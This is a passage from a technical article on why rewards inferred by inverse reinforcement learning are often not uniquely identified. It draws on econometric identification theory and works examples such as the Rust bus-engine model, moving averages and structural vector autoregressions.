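# Local but Not Global Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

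## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from a record of an agent's actions, the reward function the agent was trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer fixes the reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives examples of people who face the inverse problem. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer has recordings of expert drivers and wants a car to drive as they do. They all have data on situations, actions and what happened next, but they never observe the reward.

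The inference usually has more than one answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. The size and shape of this set depend on what the observer already knows about the agent and on how the agent turns rewards into choices.

### Markov decision processes

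For example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. In Iskhakov's course notes on the model, each bus comes into the shop once a month, and Zurcher chooses between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. Replacing the engine is expensive but lowers costs in later months, so he has to weigh future costs as well as the current month's.

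The standard description of such repeated choices is a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states s (for Zurcher, the mileage on the engine);
- a set of actions a (maintain or replace);
- transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s,a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, which economists call per-period utility or payoff (for Zurcher, minus the month's costs);
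- a discount factor γ, from 0 up to but not including 1, which is the weight on next period's reward relative to this period's.

"Markov" means that the future depends on the past only through the current state. The discount factor compounds each period, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten periods away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward today. The discount factor is written γ in machine-learning papers and β in most econometric papers.

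A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s; econometricians call it the conditional choice probability. Two further functions link rewards to policies. The value V(s) is the discounted total the agent can expect from state s onward if it behaves optimally. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a now and behaves optimally afterwards, so that

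Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)|s,a],

where E[V(s′)|s,a] averages V over the possible next states. Q therefore adds together what an action pays at once and what it leads to. Most of the trouble in the inverse problem comes from that addition.

### Two decision rules

A decision rule is an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its reward. Under exact maximisation, the agent always takes an action with the highest Q. The value of a state is then the value of its best action, V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a). Substituting this into the formula for Q gives the Bellman equation, which has exactly one solution for given r, p and γ.

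Exact maximisation fits real records badly. Except when actions tie, it prescribes one action per state, whereas different people in the same observed state make different choices, and so does the same person on different days. Under the model, even a single deviation has probability zero. An observer who sees only the best action also learns that its Q is at least as high as the others, but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if each state has a single observed action, a reward that assigns any positive value to that action and zero to the rest explains the record perfectly.

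The soft-optimal rule lets the margin show. The agent chooses each action with a probability that rises with its Q:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σₓ exp(Q(s,x)/σ),

where x runs over all the actions. This is the softmax formula, which economists know as the multinomial logit. The temperature σ sets how random the choice is. With two actions whose Q values differ by 1, the better one has probability 0.73 at σ = 1 and about 0.52 at σ = 10; at σ = 0.1 the agent almost never misses it. As σ falls to zero the rule becomes exact maximisation.

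The value function changes to match. In place of the maximum stands a smooth version of it,

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ),

and together with the formula for Q this makes up the soft Bellman equation. It too has exactly one solution. A reward, a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities thus lead to one soft-optimal policy, with no ties to break, and every action in it has positive probability.

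Econometrics and machine learning explain the randomness in the agent's choices differently. In econometrics, Zurcher maximises exactly, but each month every action carries an extra private payoff that he sees and the economist does not. These payoffs are drawn afresh each month from a Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape. In machine learning, the agent's objective includes a bonus for unpredictability, equal to σ times the entropy of its action probabilities. Kang proves that when the private payoffs average zero and the scales match, both explanations give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed trajectories, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them.

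Economists and machine-learning researchers have long worked in parallel on inferring a reward from behaviour. The question is older than either field. Kalman asked in 1964 whether observed optimal control reveals the cost function behind it, and Sargent studied a dynamic version in labour demand in 1978. Rust's bus paper became a starting point for what economists call dynamic discrete choice. Ng and Russell published their algorithms thirteen years later, with robots and animal learning in mind. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they use the same mathematics for different purposes. Economists mostly want to forecast how people will respond to a change, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to build agents that behave well.

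### The inverse problem

Rawat and Rust state the problem in one line. Solving the decision problem is a mapping

π = f(γ, r, p),

from the discount factor, the reward and the agent's beliefs about transitions to a policy. The inverse problem asks whether one can run f backwards: given π, is there a single triple (γ, r, p) that produces it? Without further restrictions the answer is no.

The first step backwards is easy. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

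σ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

for any two actions a and b. If Zurcher replaces the engine at a given mileage with probability 0.2, then at σ = 1 the Q of maintenance exceeds the Q of replacement there by log 4, or about 1.39. But only differences between actions come out, never the level of Q in a state. Nor does the figure of 1.39 reveal how much of the advantage lies in this month's costs and how much in the months to come. A manager who finds engines very expensive and cares about the future might replace at the same rate as one who finds them cheaper and cares about it less. Cao and colleagues call this disentangling of immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of the field.

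Researchers reduce the number of unknowns by assuming some of the inputs. They usually take p to be the true transition probabilities, an assumption economists call rational expectations, and estimate it from the record. They usually treat γ as known too, because choices alone do not identify it without extra assumptions or sources of information (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*). They also fix the temperature, often at σ = 1, since doubling both the reward and σ leaves the policy unchanged. Fixing σ only sets the unit in which reward is measured, but assuming a value for γ is a substantive claim about the agent, and a wrong value distorts the inferred reward.

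### Why the policy is not enough

If many rewards explain the same policy, one option is to learn the policy without inferring a reward. Imitation methods such as behavioural cloning do this by fitting π directly to the demonstrations. The policy is enough to predict more of the same behaviour in the same surroundings.

An inferred reward can help predict how people will behave when their circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data give almost no evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and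 reduce emissions. They could not have calculated this from a record of behaviour under the old tax without inferring preferences. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for robots, because a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics of its training environment, while a reward can in principle transfer to new dynamics.

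Rewards that predict the same behaviour in the old data can predict different behaviour in new data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example small enough to work by hand. There are two states and two actions, each labelled 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in every period spent in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the original environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Because its actions make no difference, a soft-optimal agent picks each of them half of the time, and it would do the same with the opposite reward, −1 in state 1.

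Suppose the transitions change so that state 0 always leads to state 1, and in state 1, action 1 keeps the agent there while action 0 sends it back. Solving the soft Bellman equation with γ = 0.9 and σ = 1 shows that an agent with the true reward stays in state 1 with probability about 0.66, and an agent with the negated reward with probability about 0.36. An engineer who had recovered the negated reward from the first environment would have fit the behaviour there perfectly, but in the new environment the machine would tend to leave the state it should stay in.

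The reward σ log π(a|s), the scaled logarithm of the policy itself, fits any soft-optimal policy π perfectly but is useless for predicting how behaviour would change under different transition probabilities. Under this reward, V is zero in every state because the action probabilities sum to one, so Q equals the reward and the softmax formula returns π. The transition probabilities do not enter this calculation. Suppose the Madison company moved a bus to a route that added mileage twice as fast. A superintendent who looks ahead would in general change the mileage at which he replaces engines, but the log-policy reward implies that he would not, so using it amounts to behavioural cloning. Rawat and Rust warn similarly that a reward learned for a self-driving car in city traffic, without separating preferences from dynamics, may work in the city and fail on rural roads.

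*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general version of this limit. Within its framework, a learned reward that has the same optimal policies as the true reward in one environment is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies after the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. The optimal policies still match if only the agent's starting state changes.

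### What unlimited data would settle

None of the ambiguity so far comes from having too few observations. Economists treat the uncertainty due to finite samples as a problem of estimation, and the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations as a problem of identification. *A general theory of identification* (2020) traces this distinction to Tjalling Koopmans, who drew it in 1949. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks, roughly, whether we would know the parameter if we knew the whole population from which the data come. If we would not, no estimator can be relied on to converge to it, so the question comes logically before any choice of method.

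In inverse reinforcement learning, if every state keeps recurring, unlimited data would reveal the agent's policy and the environment's transitions exactly. Cao and colleagues note that the frequency with which the agent takes action a in state s converges to π(a|s). Frequencies of next states converge to p(s′|s,a) in the same way. The policy and transitions together are roughly what econometricians call a reduced form, and any ambiguity about the reward that remains once they are known is permanent. Villin and colleagues express this through the sensitivity of the policy to small changes in the reward. Along some directions the sensitivity is zero, and no number of trajectories from that environment helps. One source of such directions is potential shaping, which alters the reward state by state but leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged.

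A problem can also pass the identification test and still be extremely hard to solve in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second environment to their example, in which the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount δ. However small δ is, exact knowledge of the agent's policies in both environments fixes the reward up to an added constant, which rules out the opposite reward. But as δ shrinks, the observed behaviour gets closer to optimal under the opposite reward, so a finite record gives an observer less evidence for telling the two rewards apart. More demonstrations help when both environments are observed, but not in the original environment alone, where the two rewards imply identical behaviour.

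Suppose the observer knows the policy and the transitions exactly. Only one reward may fit the behaviour, or a continuum may fit, as in the original two-state environment, where every reward that depends only on the state produces the same coin-flipping. A third possibility, which is harder to picture, is that several rewards fit perfectly but no other reward close to any of them does. The question is whether behaviour can leave exactly two possible rewards, or exactly five.

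## Local, global and set identification in econometrics

Econometricians start from a model with an unknown parameter α, which may be one number or a long list. Each value of α implies a probability distribution for the data, and two values are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution. The identified set contains every value consistent with the observed distribution and with the restrictions the economist has assumed. In inverse reinforcement learning, α would be the reward, perhaps together with the discount factor, and the data would be states and actions.

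Dufour and Hsiao (2007) give a simple example in *Identification*. A variable X is normally distributed with mean μ₁ − μ₂. If the data show that the mean is 1, any pair with μ₁ − μ₂ = 1 fits, so the identified set is a straight line in the plane of μ₁ and μ₂. If the economist also knows that μ₂ = 3μ₁, only the point (−0.5, −1.5) remains. If the assumption is instead that μ₁² + μ₂² = 25, which describes a circle, exactly two pairs fit, because the line crosses the circle at (4, 3) and (−3, −4).

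### Three shapes of the identified set

Global identification means that the identified set is a single point, as it is when μ₂ = 3μ₁. Set identification means that the set is a continuum, such as a line, an interval or a region. A point in the set is locally identified if some neighbourhood of it contains no other member of the set, so every globally identified point is also locally identified. The pair (4, 3) in the circle example is locally but not globally identified, because there is one other solution, almost ten units away.

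Usage varies a little. Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa (2025), in *Locally- but not Globally-identified SVARs*, treat a set of isolated points as a special case of set identification, though they note that the usual methods for set identification assume an interval or a region. They also apply the terms to whole models, calling a model locally identified if almost every parameter value that meets the restrictions is isolated from its observational equivalents.

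An identified set of isolated points can be infinite. Suppose a camera records, with some random error, where the minute hand of a clock is pointing, and the unknown is the total angle the hand has turned since the clock was started. If the hand points to 30 degrees, the total could be 30 degrees, 390 degrees, 750 degrees and so on, with infinitely many solutions spaced 360 degrees apart. Sentana (2019), in *Finite underidentification*, lists this countably infinite case separately from the finite one and knows of no interesting economic application of it.

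If the clock has run for at most three hours, only three totals remain. But bounding the parameter does not always leave finitely many solutions. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on all lie between 0 and 1, and each is isolated from the rest, but there are infinitely many of them, and they approach 0 without reaching it. A bounded set of isolated points must be finite if it is also closed, meaning that it includes any point its members approach. Adding 0 would close this set, but 0 would not be isolated. Closure matters for discount factors because they can be arbitrarily close to 1 but not equal to it, so infinitely many solutions could in principle approach 1.

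### A moving average with two solutions

Isolated solutions also arise in ordinary statistical models. The most obvious case, in Sentana's view, is the first-order moving average,

yₜ = eₜ + θeₜ₋₁,

where the errors e are independent, with mean zero and variance v. Each error affects y in the period when it occurs and again, multiplied by θ, one period later. The variance of y is v(1 + θ²), the covariance between neighbouring values is vθ, and values further apart are uncorrelated. Two different parameter pairs give the same figures:

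| θ | v | Variance of y | Covariance of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 × 1.25 = 5 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

There are no other pairs, because dividing the covariance by the variance gives θ/(1 + θ²) = 0.4, or 2θ² − 5θ + 2 = 0, whose only roots are 0.5 and 2. In general, (θ, v) and (1/θ, θ²v) fit equally well. If the errors are normal, the mean, variance and covariances determine the whole distribution of y, so even an infinitely long record could not separate the two pairs.

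The two values of θ still describe different processes. With θ = 0.5, an error of typical size (one standard deviation, here 2) raises y by 2 at once and by 1 in the next period. With θ = 2, a typical error raises y by 1 at once and by 2 in the next period, so its effect grows before it disappears. Time-series analysts usually assume invertibility, which rules out values of θ greater than 1 in absolute value, and so choose 0.5. Al-Sadoon and Zwiernik (2019), in *The Identification Problem for Linear Rational Expectations Models*, observe that this assumption does not restrict a model with normal errors, because the data cannot distinguish invertible from non-invertible versions. This also means that the data cannot support choosing 0.5 over 2.

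The number of solutions can depend on the true parameter value. If the true θ is 1, the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.5, and θ = 1 is the only solution. Sentana describes an opposite case, a count data model studied by Papadopoulos and Santos Silva. Its parameters generally have one solution, but they have two if the true value of a particular coefficient is zero.

### Rothenberg's test

A quadratic equation is easy to solve completely, but most models lead to equations that are not. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, gave a test that requires only derivatives at a single parameter value. Write f(y, α) for the probability density of the data y. The information matrix has as its entry in row i and column j

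E[(∂ ln f/∂αᵢ)(∂ ln f/∂αⱼ)],

the average, over the data, of the product of two sensitivities. If this matrix is singular, there is some direction in which a small change of α has no first-order effect on the density, whatever the data turn out to be. If it is nonsingular, a small step in any direction changes the distribution.

The theorem applies to models with finitely many parameters. It assumes that the density varies smoothly with α and that the range of possible data does not depend on α. It also assumes that α₀ is a regular point, meaning that the rank of the information matrix is constant near α₀. Under these conditions, α₀ is locally identified if and only if the information matrix at α₀ is nonsingular. A similar result holds for parameters that must also satisfy known constraints. When the unknowns are functions, Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014) show that the corresponding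 rank condition is often not sufficient without further conditions.

The regular-point requirement matters only when the matrix is singular. If the matrix is singular at α₀ and has the same rank nearby, following the direction of zero effect from point to point traces out a curve of observationally equivalent values. If it is singular only at α₀, there may be no such curve.

The moving average shows both possibilities. With normal errors, the distribution depends on θ and v only through the variance and the covariance of y, so the test uses the derivatives of those two quantities with respect to θ and v. The determinant of these derivatives is v(θ² − 1). It equals −3 at (0.5, 4) and 3 at (2, 1), so both solutions pass the test. At θ = 1 the determinant is zero, even though the solution is unique. The theorem does not apply there, because the determinant is nonzero at every nearby θ. Sentana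 calls this first-order underidentification and explains that it often arises when two isolated solutions merge, as θ and 1/θ do when θ approaches 1.

The test cannot detect distant solutions. Every entry of the information matrix is an average of derivatives at α₀, so the matrix depends only on how the model behaves arbitrarily close to α₀. One could change the model at distant parameter values, and even make one of them observationally equivalent to α₀, without changing the matrix. At (0.5, 4), the test correctly shows that no other solution is nearby, but it does not detect the solution at (2, 1).

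Passing the test at every parameter value does not guarantee global identification either. Suppose the camera records the two coordinates of the clock hand's tip, cos α and sin α, each with an independent normal error of variance 1. The information about the total angle α is sin²α + cos²α, which equals 1 everywhere. Every total angle is therefore locally identified, but infinitely many total angles fit the same data equally well.

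Rothenberg also proved a stronger result for exponential families, which are models whose log-density has the form

ln f(y, α) = g(y) + k(α) + Σᵢ αᵢDᵢ(y),

where the Dᵢ are known functions of the data. If the information matrix is nonsingular throughout a convex set that contains all permitted values of α, then every permitted value is globally identified. The reason is that the parameters multiply functions of the data directly. If α and α* gave the same density, subtracting one logarithm from the other would show that Σᵢ(αᵢ − α*ᵢ)Dᵢ(y) is the same number for all y. Moving from α towards α* would then leave the density unchanged, and the information matrix would be singular.

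The softmax formula has this form, and its parameters are the differences in Q divided by σ. When σ is known, the policy determines those differences, so several isolated solutions could arise only in the step from Q to the reward and the discount factor.

Rothenberg's other global result covers parameters that are the means of known functions of the data. The distribution of the data determines those means, so each parameter has only one possible value.

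### Reduced forms and equations

The exponential-family theorem does not apply to the clock example because the parameter of interest is the angle of the hand. A normal distribution with known variance is an exponential family, and the data determine its two means, which are the coordinates of the hand. These coordinates do not determine the angle, because more than one angle has the same cosine and sine.

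Economists studying identification distinguish reduced-form parameters from structural ones. Reduced-form parameters are features of the distribution that the data determine uniquely, such as means, variances and regression coefficients. Structural parameters belong to the theory of how the data were produced. If the theory implies that structural parameters α produce reduced-form parameters φ = h(α), the identified set consists of all α that satisfy this equation and the other restrictions, so finding its shape means counting solutions. Dufour and Liang (2013), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for nonlinear parametric function identification*, study a general version of this problem, recovering one nonlinear function of the parameters from another that is already identified. They call the existing literature surprisingly scarce.

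Suppose sellers in a market supply the quantity q = d·p + u at price p, and buyers demand q = −b·p + c·(income) + w, where u and w are random disturbances that may be correlated. An economist observes only income and the price and quantity at which supply equals demand. Regressing price and quantity on income gives two reduced-form coefficients. Suppose they show that one more unit of income raises the price by 2 and the quantity by 3. Income does not enter the supply equation, so extra income moves the market along the supply curve. Therefore 2d = 3, and the supply slope d is 1.5. For the demand curve, the reduced form gives only c = 2(b + 1.5), which is satisfied by b = 0.5 and c = 4, by b = 1.5 and c = 6, and by a continuum of other pairs.

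The general form of this model is the system of simultaneous equations By + Cx = u, where y lists the variables determined within the system and x those determined outside it. Its reduced form is a regression of y on x with coefficient matrix Π, and the structural matrices must satisfy BΠ = −C. Multiplying all the structural equations by any invertible matrix leaves Π unchanged, so without restrictions there are infinitely many solutions. Since Π is known, BΠ = −C is linear in B and C. Adding linear restrictions keeps the system linear, and a linear system has no solution, one solution or infinitely many. Dufour and Hsiao state the general result that a linear model is either globally identified or has an infinite number of observationally equivalent structures. They add that for models that are nonlinear in their parameters, the available mathematics is usually enough to determine only local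 identification.

### Isolated points in vector autoregressions

Models called structural vector autoregressions are the best-studied modern case of local but not global identification. A vector autoregression predicts several series, such as inflation, output and the interest rate, from their own past values. The prediction errors of the different series are correlated, and the data reveal their covariance matrix Σ. The structural version explains these errors as mixtures of independent shocks, for example a surprise change in monetary policy. With n series and n shocks of variance 1, an n × n matrix M holds the immediate effect of each shock on each series, and it must satisfy

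Σ = MMᵀ,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Since Σ is symmetric, it provides n(n + 1)/2 equations for n² unknowns. If M is a solution, so is MR for any rotation or reflection R. These solutions form a continuum, and economists need at least n(n − 1)/2 restrictions to break it up.

Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa work through an example with two series. The prediction errors have variances 0.49 and 0.13 and covariance −0.14. For these values, the immediate effects of the first shock on the two series are

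0.7x and −0.2x + 0.3z,

where (x, z) can be any point on the circle x² + z² = 1. Now suppose outside evidence shows that the first shock raises the first series by 0.5 at once. This fixes x at 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714, which is a vertical line. The line crosses the circle at z = 0.700 and z = −0.700. In one solution the shock raises the second series by 0.07, and in the other it lowers it by 0.35. An economist who found only one of them could report the wrong direction of the effect.

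The outcome depends on the value of the restriction. If the assumed effect on the first series is 0, the line passes through the centre of the circle and the solutions are (0, 1) and (0, −1). These are the same shock with opposite signs, just as economists may count either a rise or a cut in interest rates as positive. They remove the duplicate with a sign convention, usually that the diagonal entries of M⁻¹ are positive. In this example, the convention leaves only one solution for assumed effects below about 0.39, but at 0.5 both solutions satisfy it. At 0.7 the line just touches the circle and there is one solution. Above 0.7 there is none, because the prediction error of the first series has a standard deviation of 0.7 and a single shock cannot account for more than the whole error. The data would then refute the restriction.

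Restrictions that fix an effect at a non-zero value are common. Blanchard and Perotti, for instance, used external information to set some coefficients in their study of government spending and taxes. Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa find that isolated solutions can also arise when a restriction links the effects of different shocks, or when zero restrictions are non-recursive.

Recursive restrictions order the variables so that one can solve for the shocks one at a time. At each step, the remaining equations are linear except for the one that fixes the vector's length, so only the sign is undetermined. A standard three-variable model of monetary policy has no such order. Its first equation contains inflation and output, its second contains output and the interest rate, and its third contains the interest rate and inflation. Each equation omits one variable, which gives the three zero restrictions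 required for n = 3. Two different matrices still satisfy all the restrictions, because one has to solve for the shocks jointly and the condition that they be independent contains products of unknowns.

Another route to identification uses changes in volatility. If the variances of the shocks change at a known date while M stays the same, the economist has two covariance matrices. If the variances also change in different proportions, the two matrices determine the shocks except for their signs and names. Three shocks can be named in six ways, so the data may not determine which one is monetary policy. Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa apply the method to the periods known as the great inflation and the great moderation, and they find two shocks that behave as a monetary policy shock should. Both raise the federal funds rate, the main American policy rate, but by different amounts and for different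 lengths of time.

They also give a rank condition that is necessary and sufficient for local identification under equality restrictions on the coefficients or effects. A small rotation has n(n − 1)/2 independent directions, and the condition requires that a small step in any of them violate some restriction. For a given set of restrictions, the condition holds either almost everywhere or nowhere, so an economist can check it at a random parameter value that satisfies the restrictions. If the condition fails, the identified set is generally a continuum.

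When the condition holds, the number of solutions is finite or zero. With n series, there are at most 2ⁿ solutions if one can solve for the shocks one at a time, and at most 2 to the power n(n + 1)/2 otherwise. For three series, the bounds are 8 and 64 before sign conventions and other sign restrictions rule out some solutions. The larger bound reflects the number of quadratic equations that must be solved together. The likelihood has an equally high peak at each solution, and the starting point of a standard search for the maximum determines which peak it finds.

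### When local and global identification coincide

In some models, every locally identified parameter value is also globally identified. Al-Sadoon and Zwiernik review the classical system of simultaneous equations By = Ae and show that this holds under affine restrictions, which fix a coefficient, or a weighted sum of coefficients, at a known value. Here y lists the observed variables and e the independent shocks.

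Their argument is geometrical. Under their normalisation, two pairs (B, A) are observationally equivalent exactly when they give the same matrix K = B⁻¹A. The data determine K, so the equivalent pairs are the solutions of BK = A with B invertible. This equation is linear in B and A, so its solutions form a flat space, like a line or a plane. The affine restrictions describe another flat space. If two flat spaces share two points, they share the whole line through them, and the points on that line close to either one are also valid, equivalent parameters. A solution is therefore isolated only if it is the only one, and checking the rank of one matrix settles both local and global identification.

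This result depends on a normalisation that the three-variable model of monetary policy does not impose. That model has two solutions even though its restrictions, which set coefficients to zero, are affine. Al-Sadoon and Zwiernik require K to be lower triangular with positive diagonal entries when there are as many shocks as variables, which eliminates the free rotation R. The monetary policy model leaves R free, so its equivalent parameters form a curved set, and a flat set of restrictions can intersect a curved set at separate points. Al-Sadoon and Zwiernik concede that their normalisation is very restrictive and that typical models with several variables are unlikely to satisfy it. Without it, they say, the general identification problem remains open even for the simplest static model.

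They extend the result to linear rational expectations models, in which current outcomes depend on what people expect to happen later. One example is Hansen and Sargent's employment model, which has three unknowns: a discount factor, a cost of adjusting employment and a measure of returns to scale. The data determine the adjustment cost and one linear relation between the discount factor and returns to scale. The solutions therefore lie along a line, and the discount factor is not even locally identified. Once the discount factor is fixed, at 1 in their calculation, the other two parameters have a single solution.

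## When everything but the reward is known: one solution or infinitely many

In the standard setting of inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature, and has watched the agent for long enough to know its policy exactly. Only the reward is unknown. If the observer's assumptions about the reward are convex, then the number of rewards that fit is zero, one or infinity.

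### The rewards behind a soft-optimal policy

The denominator of the softmax formula equals exp(V(s)/σ), so taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s). Since Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a].

Every reward that produces the policy π has this form, with V as its value function. Cao and colleagues also prove the converse: for any function V, the formula gives a reward for which π is soft-optimal and V is the value function. If Q = V + σ log π, then σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ) = V(s), because the action probabilities sum to one. V and Q therefore solve the soft Bellman equation for this reward, and that equation has only one solution. The policy determines σ log π but does not constrain V.

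A miniature version of the bus problem shows how much freedom this leaves. A bus has low or high mileage. Replacing the engine brings it to low mileage next month. With maintenance, a high-mileage bus stays at high mileage, and a low-mileage bus moves to high mileage with probability 0.5. The superintendent replaces the engine with probability 0.1 at low mileage and 0.5 at high mileage, γ is 0.9 and σ is 1. If L and H stand for the values of the two states, the formula gives:

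| Mileage | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Maintain | −0.105 + 0.55L − 0.45H |
| Low | Replace | −2.303 + 0.1L |
| High | Maintain | −0.693 + 0.1H |
| High | Replace | −0.693 + H − 0.9L |

L and H can be any two numbers. With L = −26.97 and H = −28.58, replacement costs 5 in either state, and maintenance costs 2.08 at low mileage and 3.55 at high mileage. With L = 10 and H = 0, maintaining a low-mileage bus earns 5.4 and replacing a worn engine costs 9.7. With L = H = 0, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat V as constant in this way, which amounts to assuming a myopic demonstrator.

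In general, with |S| states and |A| actions, a reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers. The policy determines only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves |S| free numbers, which are the values V(s). Different choices of V always give different rewards. If two choices gave the same reward, their difference would equal γ times its own average over next states, which is possible only if the difference is zero, because γ is below 1. The solutions therefore form an affine space of dimension |S|, a flat set like a line or a plane that need not pass through zero. For example, a model with a hundred mileage states has a hundred-dimensional set of rewards that fit the policy perfectly.

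Economists usually describe the same set through the rewards of one reference action. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) write the rewards of every other action as an affine function of the reference action's rewards, with coefficients that depend only on the policy, the transitions and the discount factor. When these are known, the reference action's rewards in all states determine all the other rewards.

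### Potential shaping

If r and r* both produce π, subtracting one from the other cancels σ log π. What remains is

r(s,a) − r*(s,a) = h(s) − γE[h(s′)|s,a],

where h is the difference between the two value functions. This is potential shaping, and h is the potential. The directions in which one can move inside the solution set are therefore exactly the potential-shaping terms. Kang states the result as an equivalence (two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping) and traces it to work on dynamic discrete choice by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

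Shaping has no effect on behaviour because its terms cancel over time. Along any path, the agent gains h(s₀) − γh(s₁) in the first period, γh(s₁) − γ²h(s₂) in the next, and so on. The sum is h(s₀), whatever the agent does. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a manager pays a superintendent 100 for every bus that starts a month at low mileage. At the end of the month, the manager deducts 90 for every bus that will start the next month at low mileage. If the deduction is not discounted within the month, it cancels the discounted value of the next month's payment, so the scheme does not change which decisions are best.

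Adding the same constant c to every reward is a special case, with h equal to c/(1 − γ) in every state. This constant cannot be recovered from any record of behaviour over an infinite horizon. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finitely many states to general state and action spaces. The only other undetectable changes there are to the rewards of state-action pairs that the agent visits with probability zero.

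### Why there are no isolated alternatives

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its members. A disc, a plane and a half-plane are convex, while a circle and a pair of separate points are not. A point on the segment between two rewards is their weighted average, such as 70 per cent of one plus 30 per cent of the other, calculated at each state-action pair.

Convexity rules out isolated alternatives in four steps:

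1. The rewards that produce π form an affine space, and every affine space is convex.
2. Suppose the rewards that meet the observer's restrictions also form a convex set. The identified set is the overlap of the two, and it is convex too, because the segment between two members of the overlap lies in both sets.
3. If the identified set has two members, r and r*, it therefore contains (1 − t)r + t·r* for every t between 0 and 1.
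4. The distance from r to this average is t times the distance from r to r*. Taking t close enough to zero gives another solution as close to r as one likes, so r is not isolated.

An isolated solution must therefore be the only one, so local identification implies global identification. In the bus example, the rewards with (L, H) = (0, 0) and (−26.97, −28.58) both fit, so the reward a thousandth of the way from the first to the second, (−0.027, −0.029), also fits.

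This follows in a few steps from the solution set being affine. Al-Sadoon and Zwiernik use the same reasoning for affine restrictions, and it extends to convex restrictions because it uses only the segment between two solutions.

The conclusion carries over to predictions. Suppose an economist wants to predict how often engines would be replaced if a new model wore out more slowly. The prediction is a complicated but continuous function of the reward, so it changes without jumps as the reward moves along a segment. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that for a broad class of such counterfactual changes, the set of possible choice probabilities is connected, meaning it is in one piece. Under mild conditions, the possible values of a single number such as average welfare form an interval, so computing the two endpoints is enough.

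### Common restrictions on the reward

A restriction is convex if, whenever two rewards satisfy it, every weighted average of them does too. The restrictions that economists and machine-learning researchers most often use are convex.

**A reference action.** The observer fixes the reward of one action in each state, for instance because the price of a new engine is known. Two rewards that agree on these numbers have averages that agree on them too. Kang's proof also shows that exactly one solution remains. Writing r₀(s) for the known reward of the reference action and π₀(s) for its probability, the formula for r becomes

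V(s) = r₀(s) − σ log π₀(s) + γE[V(s′)|s, reference action].

This has the form of the value equation for an agent who always takes the reference action, with r₀ − σ log π₀ as its reward. Because γ is below 1, it has one solution, V, which determines every other reward. In the bus example, setting the reward for replacement to −5 in both states gives the maintenance costs of 2.08 and 3.55.

Kang calls the reference action a normalisation and not a restriction, because it does not limit which policies the model can fit. For predictions it can still be a strong assumption. If replacing a worn engine cost 6 while replacing one at low mileage cost 5, the same behaviour would imply maintenance costs of 1.63 and 3.65. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an example with firms entering and leaving a market. Researchers often set a firm's scrap value, the amount it receives on exit, to zero. If the true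 scrap value is positive, this understates the profit from entering, so the model can match the observed entry only with an entry cost that is too low. The predicted effect of subsidising entry can then even have the wrong sign. The assumption selects one reward out of a continuum, and researchers could not detect a wrong selection even with unlimited data on choices.

With linear features, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as mileage and age, with unknown weights. These rewards form a linear subspace. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the solutions are the rewards in this subspace that also solve the unrestricted problem. There may be none. If no combination of the features gives a nonzero constant reward, there may be exactly one, in which case the reward's level is also determined.

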